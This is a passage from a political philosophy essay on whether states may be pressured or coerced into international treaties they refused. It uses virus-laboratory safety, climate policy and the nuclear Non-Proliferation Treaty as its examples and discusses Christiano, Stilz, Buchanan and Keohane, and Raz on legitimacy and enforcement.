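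These rulings suggest that a state may demand from others only the care it takes itself. That would stop a government from demanding that others close their laboratories while it keeps its own open. But the test is too lenient when a government is reckless with its own citizens, since people abroad gain little from being in equal danger. It works better for risks that countries impose on each other in return for similar benefits, as with air travel, and offers little defence to a government whose research could kill millions of people who have no share in its benefits. The word "significant" in the legal rule excludes trivial risks, but someone still has to decide where the threshold lies.

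The other objection is that harming people means making them worse off, and there is disagreement about what their situation should be compared with. Suppose twelve countries each have a laboratory with an independent 1 percent annual chance of a leak. The chance of at least one leak is about 11 percent a year. If eleven countries close their laboratories under a treaty, it falls to 1 percent. The remaining government can say that it has harmed nobody, because everyone is safer than before the treaty. Its neighbours will compare their situation with one in which its laboratory is also closed, and by that comparison it exposes them to all of the remaining risk.

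The neighbours' comparison seems better. A man who has stored explosives for years does not gain a right to endanger the street because others have removed theirs. But this reply relies on the judgment that people have a right not to face such a danger. Mill also relied on a judgment about rights when he spoke of injuring interests that "ought to be considered as rights".

The judgment is easy when the danger is mass death, but much harder when a poor country burns coal in its first power stations. Whether its emissions wrong anyone depends on what share of the atmosphere it may fairly use, which the harm principle does not settle. The principle is therefore most useful against conduct that every reasonable division of rights would forbid.

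### Stopping the conduct or compelling membership

Once the man has moved his explosives to a safe store, his neighbours have no further safety claim against him, and they cannot make him join the residents' association. In the same way, the danger from the laboratories may justify forcing a government to close them or make them safe, but it does not by itself justify forcing the government to ratify the virus treaty, pay its general dues, accept its voting rules or follow its other policies. Similarly, under the climate opinion, states must make good-faith efforts to act together but "are not required to conclude treaties".

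The distinction is less clear in practice, because stopping a danger can require more than a promise. The neighbours cannot know that the laboratories are closed without seeing them, so they may insist on inspection. The government could reasonably ask for inspectors from a neutral body if it distrusts the treaty's own. It might also have to pay for inspections that its conduct makes necessary. During the trial period at Trail, the tribunal made Canada pay for the temporary controls and monitoring. But it refused to make Canada reimburse the United States for investigating the damage, because their agreement required each country to pay for its own case.

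Some conduct is dangerous only in combination with what other states do, so a state cannot know how much it must cut until others agree on their shares. A government outside a climate treaty may then have to do roughly what members do, and its formal freedom will have little practical value. It still has a real choice if it can reach the same level of safety by other means, such as replacing coal with nuclear power while the members buy wind turbines.

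Preventing harm gives no reason to coerce the government that has no laboratories and merely refuses to pay for inspectors elsewhere. Its refusal might leave a dangerous laboratory unwatched, but another government runs that laboratory. At most, it is like someone who lets a stranger drown to keep her shoes dry. Some philosophers think the stranger may force her to bear a greater burden than the rescue would have imposed, while others think he may force her to bear only as much. Both views assume that she already had a duty to help. To show that a state has a comparable duty, its neighbours need a further argument, such as Anna Stilz's claim that justice limits sovereignty.

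## The duty to cooperate and unreasonable refusal

A government with no virus laboratories endangers nobody, and if it sincerely thinks inspections are worthless, fair play may not require it to contribute to them. It may still have a *natural duty of justice*, which people owe one another as equals, regardless of what they have promised or what benefits they have accepted. When Rawls stopped relying on fair play to explain why citizens must obey the law, he turned to a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they don't exist, at least if the burden is modest.

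Maltais (2008), in *Global Warming and Our Natural Duties of Justice*, extends this duty to the whole world. He argues that no one can secure freedom or a decent life alone, and that climate change makes people everywhere depend on one another's restraint. He expects voluntary and weakly enforced agreements to fail, and concludes that people have a duty to create a global authority that can coordinate states' policies. He thinks this follows even from the premises of Rawls and Thomas Nagel, who doubted that justice makes such demands across borders. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2026), in *Climate Change*, also argue that climate change, which threatens low-lying states most, triggers duties of international cooperation. If these duties exist, a state that refuses to cooperate withholds something it owes, even if it never wanted the benefit.

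### Christiano's qualified right to refuse

The philosopher Thomas Christiano keeps the requirement of consent but limits the reasons for which a state may refuse. He applied this view to global warming in *Climate change and state consent* (2015) and set it out in general form in *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime* (2015).

Christiano begins with *morally mandatory aims*, goals that states must pursue as a matter of justice. He lists five: keeping international peace and security, protecting people from serious and widespread human rights violations, avoiding global environmental catastrophe, relieving severe poverty, and establishing a decent system of trade. He argues that any moral theory that values people's fundamental interests would support these aims, and that achieving them requires many states to cooperate. Nearly all states have also endorsed them, for example in the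 UN Charter and the 1992 climate convention. Christiano deliberately keeps the list short, but he expects it to grow more demanding as international institutions become more capable.

His reasoning seems to support adding pandemic prevention to the list. An escaped virus threatens everyone's fundamental interests, no state can contain the danger alone, and nearly every state has accepted international rules on reporting outbreaks.

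People may normally decline to join an association, even one with a worthy purpose, because they can usually support another one instead. States have less choice when an aim is mandatory and only large-scale cooperation can achieve it. Christiano still gives their consent weight, because states are far more accountable to ordinary people than any international body is, and because rules imposed from outside could damage the courts, schools and welfare systems they have built up over centuries. If China and Vietnam made joint decisions by a majority of their combined populations, Chinese voters could rewrite Vietnamese law. Giving the two countries equal weight would give each Vietnamese voter more say than each Chinese voter, and would expose China's institutions to the same danger.

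His other reason is that governments may agree that they must relieve poverty or slow global warming without knowing which policies will work. If states are free to refuse a treaty, some of them can try other policies.

That freedom has conditions. A state that declines a treaty serving a mandatory aim must explain why the treaty would not achieve the aim, or why joining would impose a crushing or severely unfair cost. The explanation may be mistaken, as long as reasonable people could accept it. Christiano (2016), in *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, adds that the state must propose a feasible alternative. He rules out three kinds of explanation:

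- **Irrational.** The state relies on beliefs that the vast majority of scientists reject, such as the belief that human activity is not warming the planet.
- **Unscrupulous.** It wants to free ride, or to carry no share of the burden at all.
- **Self-defeating.** It insists on its own scheme when doing so would wreck one that serves the aim. Drivers who switched to better traffic rules on their own would cause crashes.

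A state that refuses on one of these grounds loses its immunity from obligations it has not accepted. Others may then pressure it, and perhaps coerce it, as far as this is proportionate and prudent. Christiano sees this as a natural extension of existing law, which already voids treaties that violate *jus cogens* and lets states leave the nuclear non-proliferation treaty only for very good reasons. But his proposal goes further than either precedent, because neither makes a state join a treaty. The *jus cogens* rule limits what states can agree to, and the non-proliferation rule limits how they can leave a treaty they have already joined.

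Free riders fail the test outright. The test is also stricter than fair play towards the objector in the ten-state example, which would lose 1 by joining. Under a duty of justice, what the objector gains no longer settles the matter, because the scheme may protect people elsewhere whose lives matter just as much. A rich objector could hardly call a net loss of 1 crushing, though a poor one might reasonably call it severely unfair.

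### Stilz's analogy between persons and peoples

Christiano thinks majority rule among states would do more harm than good, at least for now. Anna Stilz is willing to let a majority of peoples make binding climate law, and argues in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance* (2024) that such law can be compatible with self-government. She presented the paper at New York University in October 2024 and does not appear to have published a revised version since.

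She first argues that self-government matters because people have a strong interest in avoiding what she calls *alien coercion*, which is coercion by a power that has no connection to their own judgments and values. She voted for John Kerry in 2004, but because she accepted the constitution under which George W. Bush won, she did not experience his government as she would have experienced one installed by a foreign army. A state that reflects its citizens' shared commitments in this way has a right to govern itself, which exists to protect those citizens.

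Charles Beitz and other critics reject comparisons between states and persons because a state has no mind of its own. Stilz agrees that it has none, but thinks it can still hold rights as a body. A university has no mind either, yet it owns its buildings, and no group of its professors or students does.

Liberal philosophers hold that a person's freedom stops where it threatens other people's basic interests, and Stilz then applies this limit to peoples. She counts three basic interests of a people: living in the places around which its members have built their lives, having a minimally just state, and governing itself. Rising seas may deprive small island nations of all three. She concludes that an industrialised country's high emissions are not an internal matter, and that a legitimate climate authority could limit them without violating the country's sovereignty. The *negative duty* not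 to threaten others' basic interests is stricter for peoples whose own are secure, and a people that lacks them may sometimes be justified in encroaching on others to obtain them.

Individuals also owe one another some help, because freedom is worth little to someone without food or education. Likewise, a people cannot govern itself without habitable land and an economy that can support just institutions. Each state is responsible for its own members first, but other states have a *positive duty* to help if the burden is reasonable, and must bear more of it if they contributed to the damage. Stilz thinks this could justify compulsory taxes to pay for adapting to climate change, and even transfers of territory to people whose land has become uninhabitable.

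The positive duty can apply even to the government with no laboratories. A pandemic could leave a poor country unable to protect its people, and a share of the inspectors' wages is a small price for making a pandemic less likely. This argument does not depend on whether the government has harmed anyone or values the inspections.

The demands that others may make are also limited. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a person must be free to choose an occupation, but loses no autonomy if someone forbids him to cut down trees in the next field. Stilz likewise wants peoples to decide for themselves whether to have a monarchy or a republic, and whether to nationalise their mines. An international body may not take over such decisions merely because it would make them more efficiently.

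### Four conditions for climate authority

According to Stilz, an international climate authority would be legitimate if it met four conditions:

1. The authority is necessary to define and enforce cooperation that justice requires, so that individuals and peoples can govern themselves as equals.
2. Its laws meet minimal standards of justice.
3. A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it.
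4. Its powers are limited, so that peoples can still arrange their institutions according to their own values.

The first condition reflects how vague the underlying duties are. Peoples acting in good faith will disagree about whether the world should aim to limit warming to 1.5°C or 2°C, how much more rich countries and past emitters should do, and which poor countries should be exempt. Stilz, like Pavel, follows Kant in denying that any one people may simply impose its own answer.

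The third condition rules out government by a club of powerful countries. Suppose the United States, the European Union and China wrote good climate rules and penalised other countries for breaking them. Some philosophers would accept this if it worked. Stilz thinks the other countries could still object that they had no say in the rules and that the three powers were treating their judgment as worthless. A people could object in much the same way to a military occupier that kept order and respected human rights.

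A "qualified" majority must include particular groups. Stilz suggests requiring majorities in both the global North and the global South, among indigenous peoples, or in each region. She prefers a system that represents peoples over a worldwide referendum, because a majority of individual voters could easily overlook a severe local harm. For example, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might benefit most people while ruining farming in a few countries, and voters in the Netherlands know little about life in the Central African Republic.

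Some governments do not represent their citizens, so their consent does little to protect those citizens' autonomy. Stilz would still give these citizens a voice through *surrogate representatives*, who might come from major civil society groups. This seems fairer than ignoring them, but someone has to choose the surrogates. A dictator may control the groups that operate openly, while exiles may have lost touch with people at home. If the assembly chooses, its majority can pick surrogates who agree with it.

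Stilz also limits coercion in two ways. Before anyone penalises a state, a public process must show that its reservations are unreasonable. The penalties must also not involve outsiders ruling inside its territory, because that would subject its citizens to an alien power. Tariffs and trade sanctions stay within this limit, but having foreign officials take over a country's power stations would not. She acknowledges that sanctions interfere with a state's freedom to choose. She sees their purpose as keeping the cooperating states together and gradually weakening the industries that oppose climate action elsewhere.

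Gradual pressure suits a problem that develops over decades better than it suits a virus laboratory that could leak next week. Stilz's territorial limit would rule out sending troops to take over the laboratory, so neighbours who thought this necessary would have to rely on the separate case for defensive force.

### Which refusals are unreasonable

Stilz's clearest example of an unreasonable refusal is a remark she attributes to President George H. W. Bush. He said in 1992, while arguing against global regulation of carbon emissions, that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation". She objects that he did not even acknowledge how that way of life harms other people. The refusal is also unreasonable by Christiano's test, because a state that will not discuss its emissions is refusing to carry any share of the burden.

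An appeal to a way of life can be a good reason to refuse. Stilz defends Bedouin herders' interest in continuing to live in Arabia, where they can keep their animals and customs, as long as they respect their duties to others. If a climate treaty banned grazing that did almost no damage, the herders could reasonably reject it because it would end their way of life. Whether such a refusal is reasonable depends on how much the practice harms others, how central it is to people's lives, and whether its defenders are prepared to take responsibility for the harm.

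Poor countries that rely on coal are a harder case. Stilz thinks such a country may reasonably insist on burning coal if it has no other way to power its development. Its refusal to stop becomes unreasonable once other countries offer enough help to build renewable energy. She takes a similar view of a mining community that a climate law would put out of work. The community may reject the law if it gets nothing in return, but not if it gets help to retrain.

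Whether a refusal is unreasonable then depends largely on the offer. Suppose a coal plant costs 100 and a clean plant with the same output costs 140. A grant of 40 removes the country's financial reason for choosing coal, but a loan of 40 at commercial rates does not, nor does a promise that the donor's next government may cancel. The country might also need engineers and a better electricity grid. On Stilz's view, unlike Guzman's, rich countries may have to provide help before they can call a poor country's refusal unreasonable and coerce it.

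A state may also accept the aim but reject how the burden is divided. Suppose states must cut emissions by 100 units in total, and an assembly that divides the cuts by wealth assigns 20 to one of them. That state thinks population is the fairer basis, which would give it 12. If it refuses to cut anything until the others adopt its formula, it is unscrupulously using a dispute about 8 units to avoid the 12 it admits it owes. If it cuts 12 and offers to let an impartial panel decide about the other 8, its position is hard to call unreasonable.

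Christiano's view would probably protect this state from coercion over the last 8 units, unless its refusal threatened to wreck the whole scheme. Stilz's answer is less clear. She holds that a law passed by a qualified majority binds every people, and that the authority may order sanctions against states that do not comply. But when she explains why coercion is permissible, she discusses only states whose refusal is wholly unreasonable. She could reply that rejecting the result of a fair vote is itself unreasonable, but her public process would then have little left to decide.

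### Who decides what counts as reasonable

Van Rooyen (2019), in *The Legitimacy of International Law*, objects to Christiano's test on the grounds that states that disagree about a treaty will also disagree about whether their reasons for refusing it are adequate, and it is unclear who should settle that.

Christiano argues that the community of states must judge whether a refusal is unreasonable, but these states have interests of their own. He himself complains that wealthy democracies have missed their targets for development aid and kept farm subsidies that hurt poor countries. David Álvarez, to whom he is replying, thinks that democracies are inherently biased towards their own citizens. Christiano doubts that the bias is inherent, citing the concern for foreigners behind some of the protests against the Vietnam War. He may be right that voters can care about foreigners, but a state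 facing sanctions needs judges that are already fair.

Stilz's definitions create a similar problem. To count as a "reasonable cooperator", a state must be willing to create global climate institutions and comply with them. A state that opposes such institutions on principle therefore fails by definition, however careful its argument, and the states that support the institutions would decide whose support matters.

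Van Rooyen, following Allen Buchanan, suggests that even if consent is sometimes unnecessary, the states that want to impose a rule should have to show that refusing it would be unjust. As a further safeguard, an impartial panel could hear the case, and the treaty's members could submit their own conduct to it. The standard is also fairly lenient, because the judges need only decide whether a reasonable government could think the refusing state is right, not whether it is right. In some cases, nobody could seriously defend the state's reasons. Letting each state be the sole judge of its own refusal would be worse, since every free rider would find its own refusal reasonable.

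The objection therefore supports limiting coercion to flagrant cases, but some refusals may still be unreasonable. It is most serious when the treaty was negotiated unfairly. Christiano requires states to negotiate as rough equals, but rich states usually have far more bargaining power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, which he co-wrote, suggests that the present international system may have only limited legitimacy for this reason, and because many governments do not represent their people. A state that rejects terms dictated by richer states has a reasonable complaint even if it shares their aim.

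### Sharing an aim without accepting the institution

In July 2017, 122 of the 124 states taking part in a UN conference voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine states that have, or are thought to have, such weapons took part. Britain said it shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons but that the ban would not work. It preferred gradual disarmament under existing agreements, especially the non-proliferation treaty of 1968.

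This appears to pass Christiano's test, since Britain gave a reason connected to the aim and named an alternative. A critic could still ask what the alternative had achieved in half a century, what Britain would do next, and by when. A state that can never answer such questions gives others grounds to doubt its good faith.

The American case against the Paris climate agreement was weaker. When President Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would withdraw, he said he cared about the environment and complained of unfair economic burdens. But each country sets its own target under the agreement and faces no legal penalty for missing it, so the United States had largely chosen the burdens he complained about.

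Britain's reply raises what philosophers call the problem of particularity, a difficulty for any natural duty. A duty to pursue an aim does not by itself explain why a state must obey one particular institution that pursues it. Stilz can answer that the duty is too vague to act on until some institution defines it, so a state that rejects every common definition is rejecting the duty itself. This answer works against a state that will accept no authority, but less well against one that would accept a different authority.

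Sometimes an aim can be achieved only if everyone uses the same rules. Christiano's example is standards for settling borders. A group of states might prefer better standards of its own, but two competing sets could cause a war. In such cases, states have a strong moral reason to accept an existing scheme with wide support, even if they would have designed it differently.

Other aims leave governments more choice in how they contribute. If the government with no laboratories dislikes the treaty's inspectors, it could spend the same money on a network that detects new diseases early. If the network protects people equally well, the government has done its share. The members could object if they had no other way to pay for inspections at a dangerous laboratory, since the network would not replace those inspections. But they would have to show that they had no other way to pay, not just that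 the government had not paid.

For Van Rooyen, a legitimate law is one that states must obey because of how it was made, whatever its content. A treaty's good aim therefore cannot make it legitimate for a state that has refused it, although forcing that state to act may still be morally justified. This is partly a dispute about the word "legitimate", but it matters in practice. Other states may be justified in making a holdout cut its emissions because the harm is grave and its excuse is weak, but this does not show that the holdout must obey the next rule their assembly passes.

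## Who may enforce rules on outsiders

A hostile neighbour may be the wrong state to force the government to close its open virus laboratories, even if keeping them open wrongs its neighbours and moderate force would be proportionate. Whoever enforces the closure has to decide how dangerous the laboratories are, how much pressure to apply and when to stop, and a rival can skew each decision to its own advantage. Several enforcers acting separately could also make conflicting demands, with one ordering the government to destroy its samples and another to hand them over.

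Who may coerce a state depends partly on the reason for coercing it. A free rider owes its contribution to the states that have contributed, so other states have no right to enforce that obligation, just as a passer-by has no right to collect a bank's loan. Any state may help stop an attack, because anyone may help a victim. It is harder to say who may enforce a duty of justice. A state owes that duty to people everywhere, who cannot all enforce it, so whoever acts for them needs some authority to do so.

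### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the Security Council have a right to rule. In their sense, a legitimate body gives others a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of a particular rule. For example, a club member who has agreed to the rules has this kind of reason to follow even a silly one. Legitimacy requires less than full justice, because people disagree about what justice requires and because working institutions are needed to make the world more just.

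They reject state consent as the test of legitimacy because it gives dictatorships a veto and because an illegitimate government cannot confer legitimacy by consenting. They also reject global democracy for now, because there is no worldwide public to sustain it. They instead propose a standard with several parts.

Democracies that respect their citizens' rights must keep consenting to the institution, perhaps by reaffirming its treaty from time to time. The institution must be *minimally acceptable* morally, so it may not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It must also offer a *comparative benefit*, and it fails this test if a feasible alternative would achieve much more and switching would not be too burdensome.

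The institution also needs *integrity*, meaning that its conduct roughly matches its procedures and goals. The UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food, lacked it. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil, and more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government. The UN bodies in charge did not follow their own accountability procedures.

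Outsiders can seldom see whether an institution meets these conditions, so Buchanan and Keohane also require it to be open to information requests and challenge. It must justify its main policies in public and give critics the information they need to test them. If it refuses, people may suspect that it fails the conditions, just as a buyer may suspect a fault in a car when the dealer won't let a mechanic look at the engine. Critics must also be able to dispute whom the institution answers to, since it can be highly accountable to too narrow a group, as the World Bank has long been to its largest donors.

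Except for democratic consent, which they treat separately, these criteria are matters of degree. An institution that lacked integrity might still be legitimate if it protected basic rights and every alternative was worse.

### What the standard implies for a non-member

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for institutions and the states they make rules for. Others have a reason not to obstruct an institution that meets the standard. The government that won't pay for inspectors should therefore not bribe them or help members deceive them, but it does not follow that the government must pay. In a footnote, Buchanan and Keohane set aside the stronger idea that legitimacy includes a right to coerce, because global institutions generally have no coercive power and do not claim the authority to coerce.

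A treaty body that meets the standard therefore needs a separate reason to coerce an outsider, such as the danger from the outsider's laboratories. The standard helps to show whether the body is fit to act on that reason. Openness matters even more for outsiders than for members, because a member that dislikes a ruling can vote against it, argue in the assembly or leave. An outsider has no vote, so it depends on the body to publish its evidence, answer objections and let independent scientists check the results. Once a body penalises outsiders, it also has good reason to answer to them.

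The requirement of democratic consent does not give any single democracy a veto, so a democratic holdout cannot count on it for protection. Switzerland joined the United Nations only in 2002, and Buchanan and Keohane do not think its absence made the UN illegitimate. An institution for preventing unjust wars would also not lose its legitimacy because a democracy waging such a war opposed it. They conclude only that there is a "strong presumption" against an institution that lacks the ongoing consent of democratic states.

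The holdout still has a good argument. The UN could be legitimate in 2001 without having authority over Switzerland, which had not yet joined. A people's right to govern itself has limits, and Buchanan and Keohane allow sanctions against a democracy that persecutes a minority, but a democracy that only declines to pay for inspectors is doing nothing comparable. Their view therefore protects a democratic holdout less than Besson's does, and less still when its refusal endangers people abroad. On Besson's view, such a holdout has no duty to obey a rule it has refused.

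### Whether democratic consent is necessary

Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, argues that Buchanan and Keohane undermine their own requirement of democratic consent. They concede that consent is not enough, because weak democracies often have little real choice about joining bodies like the WTO, voters have very little control over distant officials, and foreigners affected by the rules have no say. Karlsson Schaffer questions why legitimacy should depend on consent that is so often forced or nominal. The other parts of the standard would have to repair these defects, and Buchanan and Keohane do not show that they do.

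The objection partly succeeds. A safeguard that sometimes fails can still be worth having, and a presumption is weaker than a strict condition. These points are reasons to treat democratic consent as useful evidence about an institution, but they do not show that an institution without such consent has no right to rule.

Disagreement among democracies is a harder problem. If India rejects a treaty and Iceland accepts it, counting each state once makes them cancel out, while counting each person once gives India more than 3,000 times Iceland's weight. The same treaty could therefore pass or fail depending on the count. Karlsson Schaffer points out that the standard does not specify which count to use, or whether a flawed democracy counts as much as a good one.

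He also thinks Buchanan and Keohane mistake disagreement for a lack of information. Publishing every inspection report would help to settle how often laboratories leak, but not how much risk a country may impose on others for the sake of a vaccine. Even after a well-informed debate, someone has to make a decision that binds those who lost the argument. He also asks who should receive the "comparative benefit", since an institution that curbs irregular migration may please governments on both sides of a border and harm the migrants.

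### Authority as a service

Besson's idea that law has authority when it helps people do what they already have reason to do comes from Joseph Raz, who revisits this *service conception* in *The Problem of Authority*. Raz sets two conditions. People must act better on their reasons by following the authority's directives than by relying on their own judgment, and the matter must be one where acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. A marriage bureau, for example, might choose better husbands than most people do, but it has no authority over whom they marry because it fails the second condition.

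Suppose a government has to make 100 decisions about laboratory safety, each with two options. On its own it would get 70 right, while an international agency with records of leaks from many countries would get 90 right. If both would be wrong in 5 cases, they disagree in 30, and the agency is right in 25 of those. A government that follows the agency only when it already agrees still gets 70 right, so it can get 90 right only by also following directives it thinks are mistaken.

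Christiano objects that Buchanan and Keohane never explain why anyone should obey a beneficial institution when it seems to be wrong, instead of following only its good rules. In the calculation, the government is right in only 5 of its 30 disagreements with the institution, so it has reason to obey in all 30 if it cannot tell which 5 those are.

This kind of authority does not depend on a state having signed the treaty, so it can extend to states that haven't. It can also vary from state to state. A country with better virologists than the agency may have no reason to defer to it on seals and filters, but may still have reason to defer on how to share the costs, where its own interests bias its judgment. Raz discusses some critics' objection that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. A state that refuses to join can raise the same objection, since it has no such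 bond with the treaty body.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, defends an instrumental view. Lefkowitz argues that even an imperfect international body can judge more justly than national politicians, who usually know little about foreigners and have strong incentives to favour their own voters. On this view, a state owes its obedience to the people it would otherwise be more likely to treat unjustly, not to the institution itself.

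That does not justify enforcing every treaty on outsiders. He thinks the common rules that all states must now accept are mainly those that protect their independence, such as bans on aggression and rules about who is responsible for cross-border pollution. A rule on laboratories that could spread disease abroad seems to fit this description, but a duty to pay a treaty's general expenses fits it less well.

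A state also needs a way to recognise an authority that judges better than it does. Raz accepts, in a passage quoted in Scherz's *You Can't Tell Me What to Do!*, that an authority's legitimacy must be "knowable to its subjects". Lefkowitz uses Buchanan and Keohane's standard for this purpose. An institution that respects basic rights, follows its own rules and opens its records gives outsiders evidence that it is trying in good faith to find out what justice requires. An agency with excellent scientists but secret files may be right about the laboratories and still give the holdout state no reason to believe it.

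Christiano adapts an example from Bernard Williams as a counterexample to Raz. George, a chemist who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because a keener chemist would run it better. He must obey orders without question to keep his post, and doing so slows production. Obeying helps him act better on his own reasons, yet the Nazis have no rightful authority over him. Similarly, a small country may protect its people best by obeying a powerful neighbour that would otherwise invade. Lefkowitz's version of Raz's view largely avoids this result because its test is whether the authority is the better judge of justice, which is not why George or the small country obeys.

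Even a genuine authority may lack the right to use force. A doctor may know better than her patient which pills he needs, but she may not force him to take them. To justify coercing the government with the laboratories, an expert agency would have to point to the people that government endangers as well as to its own expertise.

### A say for those under the rules

On democratic views, people who must live under a rule are entitled to a say in making it. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the quality of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. Losing voters may have reason to accept a result even if a panel of experts would have chosen better, because the vote gave them the same standing as everyone else. Christiano adds that instrumental authority is fragile because it depends on disputed predictions. He accepts that such authority can exist but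 thinks an equal say supports a stronger kind.

One proposal is for the people of the world to elect a parliament. Lefkowitz objects that this forces states to follow common rules even when they could treat one another justly by leaving one another alone, and so makes some of them permanent minorities for no good reason. Christiano prefers negotiation among states as rough equals, and suggests that poor countries can strengthen their position by forming coalitions, much as workers form trade unions.

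Another proposal is to give people votes in proportion to what they have at stake. Laura Valentini argues that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than the British do. Lefkowitz replies that in the long run both have an equal interest in how much warming the world allows, even if a different limit would suit each. The same seems true of a virus that could kill people anywhere. If so, neither the expense of closing its laboratories nor a greater fear of a leak gives a country a claim to extra votes.

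It matters a great deal whether the members offered the outsider a vote. A government that declined a seat on fair terms cannot complain that the others excluded it, but it can still deny that declining gave them power over it. If the members never offered a seat, they are imposing rules on people they denied a say.

### Four possible enforcers

The three approaches give different verdicts on the bodies that might enforce the virus treaty.

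| Enforcer | Buchanan and Keohane's standard | Raz's test | A say for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Partly met | Depends on the case | Very unequal |
| Near-universal treaty body | Best placed to meet it | Met if its experts are able and independent | Good for members, poor for the outsider |
| Club of great powers | Mostly failed | Possible on technical questions | Denied to most states |
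| One state alone | Failed | Seldom met | Denied to all others |

The Security Council has the advantage that nearly every state accepted its authority by joining the UN. But five permanent members can each veto a resolution, while the other 188 UN members share ten elected seats. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. If the laboratories belonged to China or the United States, that state could block any penalty against itself. *The Dual Face of Sovereignty* (Koechler 2019) calls this a "coercive privilege" that contradicts the sovereign equality the Charter proclaims.

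Buchanan and Keohane think the Council's legitimacy suffers if its procedures prevent it from achieving its own goals, such as stopping mass atrocities. Raz's test is somewhat more favorable to the Council. When five powers that distrust one another all allow a measure, it is less likely that one government invented the danger. The Council's approval therefore carries more weight than its failure to approve, since a permanent member may veto a measure simply to protect itself or a friend, even when the danger is real.

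A treaty body with 180 members would represent far more of the people at risk, and rivals within it could check one another. But the outsider would have no vote, so the members could agree to shift burdens onto it. The body's inspectors might also feel obliged to find what the majority expects. The body would have a stronger claim if it left a seat open for the outsider, gave it a hearing and let an independent panel establish the facts. It would also need a way to act when one member objects, because a unanimity rule would let the outsider's closest ally block enforcement.

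A club of great powers might well have the best scientists and satellites, so it could satisfy Raz's test on whether a laboratory is leaking. It is much less trustworthy on what to do about a leak, because its members might close other countries' laboratories and keep the research for themselves. The club also fails Stilz's requirement that representatives of the world's peoples authorise the rules. Buchanan and Keohane argue that weak states generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from those acting within them, though Karlsson Schaffer calls this highly contentious. If Buchanan and Keohane are right, that is a reason to bring the club under a wider body's rules.

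A state acting alone has the weakest claim to rule outsiders, because it is accuser, judge and punisher at once. Christiano warns that even pressure short of force can become a "neo-imperial imposition" when powerful states apply it. But a state that stops an imminent leak doesn't need a right to rule. It needs only the permission that any victim or rescuer has to defend people, which ends once the danger has passed. The state should then show its evidence and leave lasting arrangements to a body that others can challenge.

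### Enforcers who exempt themselves

Even a well-designed body can lose its moral *standing*, its entitlement to make a particular demand, if its leading members break the rule they enforce. Suppose twelve countries each have one virus laboratory, and eight close theirs. Each remaining laboratory has a 1 percent annual chance of a leak. Three of the remaining four countries are great powers that keep their laboratories open for "defence" but demand that the fourth close its own. The chance of at least one leak is about 3.9 percent a year. Closing the fourth country's laboratory would lower it to about 3 percent, while closing the great powers' laboratories would lower it to 1 percent.

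The twelfth country can complain that the three powers are asking it to accept a burden they refuse themselves, which suggests that they either don't believe in the danger or have another motive. The three powers also have trouble showing that coercion is necessary, since they could remove most of the risk by closing their own laboratories. But the eight countries that have closed theirs can demand that the twelfth do the same without hypocrisy, because its laboratory has a 1 percent chance of leaking and their people face that risk.

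*Waving the Banner of Democracy* (Nili 2024) discusses a similar puzzle about democracies that impose sanctions on autocracies. People often see a charge of hypocrisy as an obvious attempt to change the subject, yet still feel that it has some force. Nili observes that the charge keeps some of its force even when the accused admits to the same fault. In the case of the laboratories, a state that admitted the fault would still be keeping its own open.

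### The nuclear treaty's two classes of state

The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) create this problem. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear States Do Not Comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2015). Only the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections. In return, Article VI commits all members, including the five, "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that states must also conclude such negotiations.

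*International Law and State Allegations of Double Standards* (Lewis, 2025) says that governments complaining of double standards commonly mean unequal application of the rules, selective enforcement or institutional bias. The nuclear treaty is open to all three complaints. It allows five members to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and the same five hold vetoes in the Security Council. In *The UN's 80-year struggle with nuclear weapons hypocrisy*, the South African politician Alvin Botes (2025) adds that members face scrutiny and penalties while Israel's nuclear status goes largely unchallenged, and he calls the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". Israel has not broken the treaty because it never joined, but this makes the result stranger, since a state that accepted the common rule faces closer inspection than one that refused it.

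The five nuclear-weapon states can answer that the other members accepted the treaty's two classes of membership when they joined, and that Article VI sets no deadline. The world's nuclear stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But the United States and Russia made most of those cuts, China's arsenal has been growing, and the promise to disarm is more than half a century old. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) takes up this complaint. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended in deadlock, though Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful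 uses of nuclear technology.

A new nuclear state still adds risks of war, accident and theft, and its neighbours would suffer from them whether or not Washington or Moscow had kept its promises. If the nuclear powers' hypocrisy cancelled every right to prevent proliferation, people who never had nuclear weapons would lose their protection because of what those powers did. This argument is strongest when the threat is imminent, and a state may then act to stop it even if it keeps nuclear weapons itself.

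The argument is much weaker as a defence of permanent privilege. The five nuclear powers may have grounds to stop a particular weapons programme, but those grounds do not entitle them to decide permanently who may have nuclear weapons. The more than 180 states that have given up nuclear weapons under the treaty are in a better moral position to demand that others do the same, as are inspectors who answer to those states.

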